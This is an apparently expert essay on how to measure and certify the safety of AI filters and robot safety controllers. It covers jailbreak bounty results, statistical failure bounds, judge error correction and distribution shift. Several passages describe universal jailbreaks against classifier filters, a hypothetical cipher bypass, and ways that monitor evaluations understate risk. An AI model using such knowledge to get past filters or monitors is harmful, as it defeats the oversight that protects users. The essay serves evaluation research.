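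In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get eight questions about chemical weapons past a version of the filter. About 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another's method was borderline. If the company had stopped the test after five days, it could have truthfully reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

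### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems by how often testers found a "high-risk vulnerability", an attack that gets the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
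| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system. Its one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no attack got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that this system was the most robust of the four.

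The counts are too small to support that ranking firmly, even if we generously assume that attempts are independent. Under that assumption, if the production system were exactly as weak as the oldest one, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts and would see one or none about 12% of the time. If it were as weak as the exchange classifier, we would see one or none about 48% of the time. The data therefore give modest evidence that the production system improves on the oldest one and almost none that it improves on the exchange classifier. Anthropic also changed the conditions between campaigns by raising the top prize to $35,000, replacing four of the eight questions, and placing the filters around different models.

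No bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions on the two-stage cascade, but this result holds only for the people who took part. According to a footnote in the paper, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, introduced an automated technique that, according to AISI, generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

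### System cards and government tests in 2026

Anthropic's June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Fable 5's cyber filter flagged 407 of 410 episodes of ExploitBench, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. The episodes were repeated runs on only 41 vulnerabilities, so they are far from independent, and the 0.7% miss rate is weaker evidence than it would be from 410 separate tests. ExploitBench's tasks also don't try to disguise what the model is doing. The result therefore applies to open attempts at exploitation, which the filter flagged after 27 turns on average.

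The card separately concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". That judgement draws on internal red-teaming, a bug bounty and outside testers. The bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak.

Fable 5's filters also intervene fairly often. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early finding that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, so up to 5% may have involved one. This can't be compared directly with the 0.05% in the table, which is measured per query and comes from a filter with a narrower scope.

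Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Fable 5.1, published in September, says the company has "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak". "Critical" is the highest of five bands on Anthropic's draft scale, with each band meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The statement could therefore be true even if the company had found jailbreaks in the "high" band. A jailbreak's rating depends on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it.

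A jailbreak's rating can also change while the filter stays the same, because the scale measures what the attacker gains over existing tools. A claim about severity should therefore include the date of the rating. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been severe then, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

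OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure the models' own trained refusals, so they aren't miss rates for the separate filter. They support OpenAI's statement that Astra is "significantly more robust" than its predecessor, which the company bases on offline tests and on internal and external jailbreak testing. They don't measure how often a new attack would succeed.

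Government testers have bypassed safeguards more often than bounty participants have. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's then-newest chatbot. Computer Weekly reports that every system the institute had tested could be bypassed in some way, although finding a universal jailbreak had gone from taking minutes to taking several hours over several model generations.

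A six-hour success and a 1,000-hour failure don't necessarily mean one company's filter is much better than another's. The testers, their access, and their targets all differed.

### Why failed attempts don't give a failure rate

The zero-failure bound assumes that test hours are drawn at random from future attacks and that no hour influences another. Red-teaming doesn't meet these conditions, so the 4,720 hours spent on the 2025 prototype (the central estimate) don't justify claiming, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours.

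Attackers vary greatly in skill, and the people who join a bounty aren't a random sample of those who will attack the product. The two-stage cascade held against the bounty participants but not against the outside experts. Hundreds more bounty participants might still have missed what the experts found.

The total also doesn't show how the hours were divided. The average was about 26 hours per active participant in the first bounty and about 11 in the public demo. The one universal jailbreak that testers found for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. If a bypass requires 100 hours of one person's work, a thousand people who each stop after 26 hours may never find it, even though their total is 26,000 hours.

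Attackers also learn. In the public demo, all four complete successes came in the last two of seven days. If successes were equally likely on each day, the chance of this would be about 0.7%. Participants were building on what had worked on earlier questions, and Anthropic had added prizes on the third day. Once someone has a universal jailbreak, they can use it repeatedly or share it, so many successful attempts can follow a long run of failures.

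Testers stop for reasons that may have little to do with the filter. Sharma and colleagues note that participants earned their payouts once they reached half the detail of an unprotected model, which gave them little reason to look for stronger attacks. Others may leave because they are bored or think they won't win. Testing can therefore turn up no successful attacks either because the filter is strong or because the bounty pays badly.

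Differences between bounty participants and real attackers can bias the results in either direction. Participants knew how the filter was built, and Anthropic told them which of their answers met the threshold. A criminal would usually lack that help and might lose their account after repeated blocks, but could have more time, money or specialist tools. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

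The choice of attacks matters in automated tests too. *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading*, a case study AISI published in November 2026, warns that this choice can undermine a claim that a monitor is reliable. If a developer runs 10,000 variations of attacks that the filter already handles well, the measured attack success rate will be low, but an attacker will pick whichever attack works best.

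### Claims about effort

Red-teaming can support a claim about effort: people with stated skills and access spent a stated amount of time on a stated target, and this is what they achieved. Anthropic published enough about its public demo to write one:

In a trial open to the public and planned to last seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking one unchanged version of the filter. An automatic grader told participants whether their answers counted, and from the third day they could win $10,000 or $20,000. Nobody obtained answers to all eight chemical-weapons questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

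The trial ran for its planned length, so Anthropic didn't stop it at a convenient moment. The grader made the task easier than a real attack, because a criminal would have to test an answer by trying to follow it. Because anyone could take part, the trial provides little evidence about what a well-funded team of specialists could do.

The choice of test questions matters just as much. In the first bounty, only four reports contained an answer to the hardest question with half the detail of an unprotected model's, while more than 30 contained an answer to the easiest. A developer could make the filter look stronger by choosing harder questions. Sharma and colleagues recommend questions that a malicious person would need answered.

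Estimates of red-teaming time should include a range and explain how they were made. The figure of 4,720 hours comes from usage logs calibrated against participants' own reports, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The researchers warn that self-reporting may inflate it, and their summary gives the more cautious figure of "over 3,000". For automated attacks, the number of queries and the amount of computation are more informative than hours, since a program can send thousands of queries unattended.

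An effort claim helps a developer plan a response. If capable testers need about 30 hours to find a serious bypass, the developer has to notice an account that keeps triggering the filter well before 30 hours have passed. The estimate applies only to the first person to find the bypass, because if that person publishes the method, the next attacker may need only minutes.

### The limits of testing for very rare failures

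Testing is also limited when nobody is attacking the system. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers, who were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. With no deaths in testing and 95% confidence, the zero-failure bound gives

3.0 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles.

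A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If the developer changed the driving software in that time, the earlier miles would have been driven by a different system. *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* (Hess, Piscol and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of test miles as one reason to use filters with proofs.

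Aviation has stricter targets, and a common one for life-critical flight software is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in 1993 that testing can't establish the reliability such software requires. To show with 95% confidence that software meets this target would take three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on 10,000 machines running at once.

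In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini described the problem for an assessor who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failing. Under a standard way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%, so a failure-free year of testing gives about even odds of a failure-free year in use.

The chatbot in the earlier example gets 10 million requests a day, so it accumulates cases much faster than a fleet of cars. It receives three million in about seven hours. If none of those end in harm, that is enough to bound the share of requests that do at one in a million. But someone has to check every outcome, which would take 50,000 hours at a minute each. If one request in 100,000 is harmful, as before, the sample contains only about 30 harmful requests. Catching all 30 would show, with 95% confidence, only that the filter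 misses at most 9.5% of harmful requests.

### Using evidence from outside the test

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out in 2011, lets an assessor combine test results with other evidence, such as the quality of the design or the record of similar products. Ordinary Bayesian methods need a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before testing. Few people can justify one, so the conservative method requires much less.

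In a simple version, the assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at most some low value e. The method then considers every prior that fits this statement and uses the one that gives the least favourable conclusion. To support a claim that the rate is at most b, where b is larger than e, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at e and the rest just above b. A system just above b breaks the claim but has the best chance of getting through the test unnoticed. After n independent cases without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is at least

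θ(1 − e)ⁿ / [θ(1 − e)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose engineers can justify 90% confidence that a car is at least ten times safer than a human driver. To become 95% sure that it is at least as safe as a human driver, they need about 76 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. If they can justify only 50% initial confidence, they need about 300 million. If their initial belief is only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver, no amount of driving without a death raises the guaranteed probability above their initial confidence.

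The saving therefore comes entirely from the initial belief, and an auditor should examine what supports it. For a braking system, the support might be a proof and years of data on similar brakes, but the history of bypasses in language-model filters is a reason to start with low confidence in them. The formula also treats test cases as a random sample of future ones, so, like the ordinary bound, it is unreliable against attackers, who don't choose their inputs at random.

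### Forecasting rare behaviour from smaller samples

A test that records only success or failure loses information about near misses. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times out of 1,000, a single try will almost certainly produce a refusal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It uses the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

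The forecast relies on a pattern in the most dangerous queries. Let p be the probability of a harmful answer that only one query in n exceeds. The researchers found that −ln p tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the top one in 100 queries (p is about 0.0006%) and 8 for the top one in 1,000 (about 0.03%). Each tenfold step then multiplies −ln p by two thirds, so the forecast is 5.3 for the top one in 10,000 (about 0.5%) and 3.6 for the top one in 100,000 (about 3%). A test of 1,000 queries may therefore produce no harmful answer and still provide evidence of greater risk at 100,000.

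Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test, using a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows. They tested this method on queries, written by another language model, that asked how to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast how dangerous the worst of 90,000 would be, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

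Across all their tests of this kind, 72% of forecasts were that close. Some were much further off, and the average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer over the whole deployment. That chance can be high even when each query has only a small chance of getting one, because the chances add up over many queries.

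Most of these experiments measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. A model can give the same dangerous instructions in many ways, so measuring the overall risk requires sampling many answers to each query. In a smaller experiment that used sampling, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. To apply the method to a filter, a developer would have to sample from the complete system with the filter switched on.

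*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates each query's risk with less compute, then calculates the chance that at least one of n future queries will exceed a chosen risk level. If a share q of queries exceeds that level, the chance is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. The test used 7,725 queries, made by rewording 309 originals 25 times each, with 30% for evaluation and 70% standing in for deployment. The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times the size of the evaluation set, so the test extrapolated much less far than the hundredfold case above. If rewordings of the same original appear in both sets, the task is easier still.

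All these forecasts assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. The test must also be large enough to show how the most dangerous queries behave, and the pattern must continue beyond the tested range. Jones and colleagues checked it over at most a thousandfold increase in queries, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion covers a millionfold increase.

Jones and colleagues also studied only attackers who don't adapt, and they acknowledge that real attackers may change their queries in response to the model. A forecast can therefore help estimate how often a large number of ordinary or careless requests will produce harm, but it can't predict what a determined attacker will discover. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, when the developer can refit the line to users' actual queries.

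## Checking that the model and the judge of harm are accurate

A safety proof for a robot relies on equations that describe the robot, and a chatbot's failure rate is the share of its answers that a judge (a person, rule or model) labelled harmful. If the equations or labels are wrong, the claim can be false even if every calculation is correct. Engineers can allow for both kinds of error only if they can quantify them.

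### Adding model error to a barrier condition

The barrier filters described earlier pass a command u only if h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x), where h is the safety margin and f(x, u) is the next state. A filter with learned dynamics replaces f with a model f̂, trained on recorded motion, whose predictions are slightly off.

Suppose the real next state is never further than r from the predicted one. If h has Lipschitz constant L, its values at the two states differ by at most L · r, so

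h(f(x, u)) ≥ h(f̂(x, u)) − L · r.

To protect the real machine, the filter has to demand more of the prediction:

h(f̂(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(x) + L · r.

Combining the two inequalities cancels L · r and leaves the original condition for the real next state. The step-by-step safety proof then works as before.

The extra term makes the robot keep farther from the boundary. Let h be a robot's margin in metres, with L = 1, γ = 0.2 and a model error of at most r = 5 centimetres per step. When the margin is 1 metre, the predicted margin after the next step must be at least 85 centimetres instead of 80. At 25 centimetres, the predicted margin may not shrink (0.8 × 25 + 5 = 25), and below that it must grow. The robot therefore can't plan to come closer than L · r / γ, which is five times the maximum model error. In a passage where the margin is 20 centimetres at most, the filter permits no command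 at the widest point, because the predicted margin would have to be 21 centimetres. Even standing still is ruled out, because a single error bound for all states assumes the model could be 5 centimetres wrong about a robot at rest.

If the engineers leave the term out and the errors always push towards the boundary, the real margin can fall towards −25 centimetres while the filter approves every command.

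Kaypak and colleagues derive a similar term for systems with random disturbances. Their learned model predicts the average next state and the spread around it, and the term is L times the sum of the largest errors in those two predictions. If the filter has at least that much margin at every step, their bound on the probability of failure applies to the real machine. They keep L small by building the barrier from networks whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value, but they assume the limits on the two errors instead of measuring them. After five failed attempts to find commands that satisfy the barrier condition, their planner enters a recovery mode, where it drops the condition and looks for the best way back. The proof doesn't cover that period.

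### Estimating the error bound

The obvious way to estimate r is to run the machine, compare each prediction with what happened, and record the largest error on each run. If an engineer sets r to the largest error in 299 independent runs, the binomial formula gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of future runs will contain a larger one. The barrier proof requires a limit that the error never exceeds, so with this estimate of r it supports only a PAC-style guarantee instead of a deterministic one.

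The calibration runs must also use the controller that the engineers will deploy, which makes the problem circular. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, point out that r affects the filter's commands, which determine the states the machine visits, and the model may be less accurate in those states. In their example, a point on a line is safe while its position is zero or above, and the model reverses the direction of the controls. During calibration, a constant command happens to move the point away from danger, so every run is safe, and an error bound of about 1.34 covers the model error in 90% of runs. Using this bound, the filter then issues a command that the model predicts will push the point strongly away from the boundary. The command instead drives the point across the boundary from practically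 every starting position, and the model error exceeds the bound every time.

Few real models are this wrong, but the example proves that a larger margin isn't always safer, because the error bound has to hold when the filter that uses it is running.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues solve the problem by recalibrating in rounds and adding an allowance for each change of margin. Suppose the old margin is 0.10, the newly measured error is 0.12, and changing the margin can raise the error by at most a fifth of the change. The new margin is then 0.125, because the change of 0.025 could add 0.005 to the measured 0.12. That fraction is hard to know in practice because it depends on how sharply the real, unknown machine responds to changes in state and command. The paper's formula for it also grows exponentially with the length of the run.

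Other researchers keep correcting the model while the machine operates. In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) start from known equations for a 38-gram drone and train a small network during flight to predict the residual, the difference between the motion those equations predict and the drone's actual motion. Conformal prediction uses the network's recent errors to set a bound, and the filter allows for any residual within that bound.

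In simulation, the researchers aimed for a bound that would contain the true residual 60% of the time. In the version that learned from scratch, the bound contained it 57% to 67% of the time, and the simulated robot never came too close to an obstacle. They then raised the target to 90% and flew the real drone past two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second. With all four versions of the filter, the drone came closer to the obstacles than permitted, for 0.38% to 1.43% of the flight time. With a more cautious filter that didn't learn the residual, it was too close only 0.06% of the time, but it stayed further from the obstacles on average.

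The conformal bound applies to one moment at a time, so these violations don't contradict it. A 150-second flight with 100 commands a second has 15,000 moments, so a 90% bound could be wrong at about 1,500 of them. Because the drone can't measure the residual directly, Pan and colleagues also had to estimate it from noisy position and velocity data, which adds an error that the bound ignores. They prove a second bound that avoids this approximation, but they tested it only in simulation. In one test, it kept the robot an average of 1.10 metres from the obstacle, compared with 0.16 metres for the approximate bound.

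*V-OCBF* (2025) tests how much error a filter can tolerate instead of estimating r. It added random noise to a simulated vehicle's commands, with 500 trials at each noise level, and found that the share of safe trials fell only slightly. This is useful evidence about random errors, which partly cancel out over many steps. The test would not show how well the filter works when the model is wrong in the same direction every time, for example by always underestimating the stopping distance.

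### From simulated runs to real ones

A simulator is also a model, so a certificate based on simulated runs, such as Lin and Bansal's 3.7 million vehicle simulations, applies only to the simulator. To extend it to the real machine, engineers can start real and simulated runs from the same states and measure how far the paths diverge.

If the real and simulated paths stay within 10 centimetres of each other in all 299 randomly chosen pairs, we can say with 95% confidence that at most 1% of real runs will diverge further. Suppose also that at most 0.1% of simulated runs come within 10 centimetres of an obstacle. A real collision requires either a larger divergence or a simulated near miss, so at most 1.1% of real runs end in a collision. Millions more simulated runs could remove only the 0.1%, and reducing the remaining 1% takes more real runs.

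If none of the 299 real runs had ended in a collision, they would have supported a bound of 1% without simulation. Simulation helps when the engineers want to reuse the measured divergence for new obstacle layouts. To do so, they have to assume that the simulator is equally accurate for those layouts, even though the filter will issue different commands in them.

### What *C-SafeGen* certifies

Language models have no equation for harm, so a second trained model often judges it instead. The certificate in *C-SafeGen* depends entirely on such a model. As the language model writes, a guardrail model scores the text so far at the end of each claim, roughly a sentence, giving a probability for "safe" and for each category of harm. If the probability of "safe" doesn't exceed that of the most likely harm by more than a set threshold, the system deletes the latest claim and has the language model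 write it again. If the language model gets stuck, the system perturbs that model's internal memory so that it produces something different.

The paper defines an answer's risk as 1 minus the probability the guardrail assigns to the answer being safe. The developer generates answers to a calibration set of prompts, averages their risk, and calculates an upper bound using two standard inequalities. For example, if 500 answers have an average risk of 5%, the bound is about 7.5% with 95% confidence. The theorem is stated as a bound on the risk of an individual answer, but its proof uses inequalities about averages and so supports only a bound on the average risk. An average risk of 5% could mean that one answer in 20 is certain to be harmful.

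The researchers tested the system on two collections of harmful requests, with added strings of text designed to jailbreak the model. It had the lowest certified and measured risk of the six approaches they compared, and its risk stayed below a target of 10% in every setting they tested. With caching, it took under 5 seconds per answer, whereas generating ten answers and picking the safest took more than 40.

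However, the guardrail that approves the text also supplies the risk score. With two categories and a threshold of 0.9, the guardrail approves a text only if it gives "safe" a probability above 95%. Any answer that passes a final check therefore has a risk score below 5%, whatever it contains. A guardrail that gave every text a 100% probability of being safe would produce an even better certificate, certifying a risk of at most 0.6% from 500 answers. The certificate bounds the risk the guardrail assigns to the answers, not how many of them people would consider harmful. The paper acknowledges in its appendix that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality.

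That quality varies widely. The default guardrail, Llama Guard 3-8B, caught only 54% of harmful responses across five benchmarks in *RealGuard* (2026). The researchers used ShieldGemma-9B for the certified bounds. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that its F1 score ranged from 44 to 86 on six benchmarks. F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect classifier scores 100. Yet smaller models from the same two families blocked over 98% of harmful medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026). A developer can't assume that a guardrail's accuracy on one type of text holds for another.

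Rewriting text until the guardrail approves it can also concentrate the guardrail's mistakes. Suppose 90% of a jailbroken model's drafts are harmful, and the guardrail passes 46% of harmful drafts and 95% of harmless ones. If the model keeps trying until a draft passes, about 81% of the approved answers are harmful. *C-SafeGen* proves that, without the memory perturbation, its answers follow the distribution used in this calculation, which is the language model's own distribution restricted to text that the guardrail approves.

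### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A developer who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct a measured failure rate. Suppose a judge flags 0.1% of a chatbot's outputs as harmful, catches 60% of real failures, and clears 99.99% of harmless outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For failures, it reads

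true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false-alarm rate).

Here, that is (0.1% − 0.01%) / (60% − 0.01%), or about 0.15%. If a million outputs include 1,500 failures, the judge flags 900 of them and misses 600. It also flags about 100 of the 998,500 harmless outputs, so it flags about 1,000 outputs in total, or 0.1%.

The uncorrected figure was a third too low, but an uncorrected figure can also be too high. If the judge cleared only 99.9% of harmless outputs, false alarms alone could account for all 1,000 flags, and the corrected rate would be zero. False alarms matter more when an attacker generates many candidate answers and the test counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them, because each extra candidate is another chance of a false alarm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that false alarms can accumulate this way, and reports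 that judges become less reliable when the attack, the model or the data changes.

### How many human labels it takes

The corrected rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's two error rates, which developers get by comparing its verdicts with human labels. To estimate its 60% detection rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, they need about 370 human-labeled real failures. Even if the false-alarm rate were known exactly, the true failure rate could then be anywhere from about 0.14% to 0.16%. Estimating the false-alarm rate of 0.01% to within half its value takes about 154,000 harmless outputs, because the judge wrongly flags only one in 10,000.

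People can avoid most of that work by reading the flagged outputs instead. The judge flags only 1,000 outputs in a million, and about 900 of those will be real failures. Since the judge catches 60% of failures, dividing 900 by 0.6 gives a total of about 1,500, without a separate estimate of the false-alarm rate.

There is no similar shortcut for estimating the 60%. A fair estimate has to include the kinds of failure that the judge misses, and at a true rate of 0.15%, people would have to read nearly 250,000 random outputs to find 370 failures. A developer may instead use failures written by red-teamers or another model, but the 60% then describes only how well the judge recognises those failures.

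Lee and colleagues show that their correction still works if failures are more common in the calibration data than in the test data, but not if the failures in the test data are harder to recognise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that reusing a judge's error rates for a new chatbot assumes the judge makes the same mistakes on both chatbots' answers. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable for weak judges, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

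*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the correction into a pass-or-fail test. To certify that at most 0.2% of outputs are failures, a developer using the judge above would require it to flag less than 0.13% of them (0.01% + 59.99% × 0.2%). The test then lowers this limit further to allow for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. If the judge is poor enough, the developer does better using the human labels alone. The paper's main illustration uses 100 human labels and a limit of 25% on the failure rate. Lee and colleagues similarly find that about 200 human labels can give an interval 10 percentage points wide. Neither 100 nor 200 labels is nearly enough for failures that occur once or twice in a thousand outputs.

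Human labels can be wrong too. Lee and colleagues treat them as the truth and assume that people agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disagreements. But labellers can follow their instructions perfectly and still miss any harm the instructions leave out. If the instructions cover violence, sexual content and hate but not medical advice, labellers will mark a recommendation to take a fatal dose as safe. More labels would make the estimated failure rate more precise, but the estimate would still leave out that harm. An auditor therefore needs to read the labelling instructions as well as the judge's accuracy figures.

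### The debate over "guaranteed safe AI"

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues propose that developers prove an AI is safe relative to an explicit model of the world and an explicit definition of harm. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification. The proof may establish a probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. They argue that testing is too weak for highly capable and autonomous systems because it can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't show that there is none.

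Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that such proofs are about symbols, and that nobody can model the most worrying threats well enough for the proofs to hold in the real world. To prove that an AI's biology advice is harmless, for example, the verifier would need a model of human bodies, of how diseases spread, and of what people will do with the advice, as well as accurate starting measurements. The specification raises a similar problem because "harm" has no agreed formula. A developer could train a classifier to recognise it, but that would raise the same problem as in *C-SafeGen*.

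Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, wrote in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that the approach doesn't promise certainty about the world. Its supporters say that a model can predict a range of outcomes instead of a single one, and that a specification can rule out particular disasters without defining all harm. A monitor can compare the predictions with measurements and switch to a simple backup controller when the two don't match. AI systems could also help write the models, which human experts would review.

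These replies are convincing for some systems. A predicted range plays the same role as the error bound r, and if it is too wide, the AI may have no permissible action left, like the robot in the narrow passage. The backup controller has to work from whatever state the system is in when it takes over. Engineers can often meet these requirements for an electricity grid, because they have equations, sensors and agreed limits on voltage and frequency. For a general chatbot, whether an answer is harmful can depend on what a reader does with it months later, and no existing model bounds those effects tightly enough to be useful. Better automated theorem provers will reduce the work of verification, but they can't show that the world model is accurate or that the specification is complete.

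Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is trying the approach through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. The goal is a "gatekeeper", a system that uses AI to build a world model and checks another AI's proposed actions against it before they take effect. Since 2024, ARIA has funded researchers to develop mathematical languages and software for writing such models and checking proofs about them. It has also paid teams to prepare trial applications in fields such as energy and healthcare. Late in 2025, the agency dropped a planned £18 million award for a new organisation that would have developed the programme's machine learning. It put more emphasis on the modelling and proof tools because general-purpose AI models were improving quickly.

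## Checking that deployment resembles the test conditions

A developer who calculates a failure rate correctly, using an accurate judge, can still publish a figure that no longer applies. PAC-style bounds and conformal thresholds hold only while the cases a filter processes in deployment resemble the test cases. A difference between the two is called distribution shift, and it has several causes.

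Some shifts are gradual. A delivery robot's tyres wear down, and chatbot users ask about different things each year.

Deployment can suddenly stop resembling the test conditions when the developer puts a new model or product behind the same filter. Suppose the old chatbot couldn't read a certain cipher, so it answered harmful requests in that cipher with nonsense. The new chatbot can read the cipher and answers the requests. The prompts and the filter haven't changed, but harmful answers now reach users, and a monitor that checks only the prompts wouldn't detect the difference.

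The filter can also change which cases it receives. A robot that brakes early ends up in different places than one that brakes late, and an agent may respond to a blocked command by trying another. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the argument that an effective model should change the world, so a shift can be a sign that the system is working.

People adapt too. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes how attackers discover a jailbreak and share it on social platforms, after which many others adopt it.

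### How much a failure rate can rise

The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. "The filter fails" is one such event, so

deployment failure rate ≤ ε + d,

where ε bounds the failure rate under test conditions and d is the distance between the test and deployment distributions. Another bound uses the largest likelihood ratio. If no kind of case is more than M times as common in deployment as in the test, then

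deployment failure rate ≤ M · ε,

because each kind of failure can become at most M times as common.

Suppose ε is 0.1%. Then 1% of traffic becomes a new kind of request that never appeared in the test, and the filter fails on half of these requests. If it still fails on 0.1% of the rest, the new rate is

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.6%.

A change in one request out of 100 made failures six times as common. The total-variation distance is 1%, so the first bound gives 1.1%, almost exactly the failure rate we would see if the filter failed on every new request. The second bound is useless here, because no finite M covers a kind of request that was absent from the test.

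The second bound is often better when familiar requests change in frequency. Suppose non-English requests rise from 30% to 60% of traffic, while the mix of requests within the English and non-English groups stays the same. The total-variation distance is 30%, so the first bound is 30.1%. But no kind of request has more than doubled in frequency, so the second bound is 0.2%.

Both bounds require a "case" to include everything that determines whether a failure occurs. With the cipher, the distribution of prompt-answer pairs changed even though the distribution of prompts stayed the same.

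Conformal thresholds have a similar bound. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that a shift can reduce coverage by at most the total-variation distance between the old and new distributions, but describes estimating this distance as impractical without their densities. Nobody can write down a density for the prompts people send to a chatbot.

A developer can sometimes get a tighter bound by comparing scores instead of raw data, as *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) does. If harmful prompts get longer but their danger scores have the same distribution as before, a threshold on the score misses the same share of them. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which depends only on the probability that a score falls below each value. In one example, the total-variation bound would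 subtract 200 percentage points from the promised coverage and so guarantee nothing, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound still supports 90% coverage for large samples.

The bounds are most useful for deciding how much traffic can change before a claim may no longer hold. Suppose a developer has established a failure rate of 0.1% and promised a rate of no more than 0.5%. If the filter might fail on every request of some new kind, those requests can make up only about 0.4% of traffic. At that share, someone would have to read about 750 randomly chosen requests to have a 95% chance of seeing even one of them, and would also have to recognise it as new.

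### A filter that disturbs its own guarantee

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) gives the clearest example of a filter that changes the conditions of its own test. A simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle while avoiding an oncoming one. Its ordinary controller ignores both vehicles. A neural network estimates a safety value for each state, which is positive if a learned fallback could keep the car safe from there. The filter switches to the fallback when the controller's next command would lead to a state with a value of zero or less.

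The network sometimes overestimates safety, so the researchers calibrated a correction, q. They ran the car 10,000 times with the filter switching to the fallback when the estimate reached zero, picked one random state from each run, and let the fallback take over from that state to find its true value. They chose q to be at least as large as the overestimate in about 94% of cases. The deployed filter subtracts q from every estimate, so it switches to the fallback earlier.

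Split conformal prediction should keep the corrected estimate no higher than the true value with at least 94% probability. But this requires the states in use to be exchangeable with the calibration states, which came from runs that switched at zero, and switching earlier takes the car through different states. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues found the same circularity in error bounds for learned models of motion. The fallback may also behave unpredictably when it takes over far from any hazard, because it learned mainly from states where the controller was about to enter danger.

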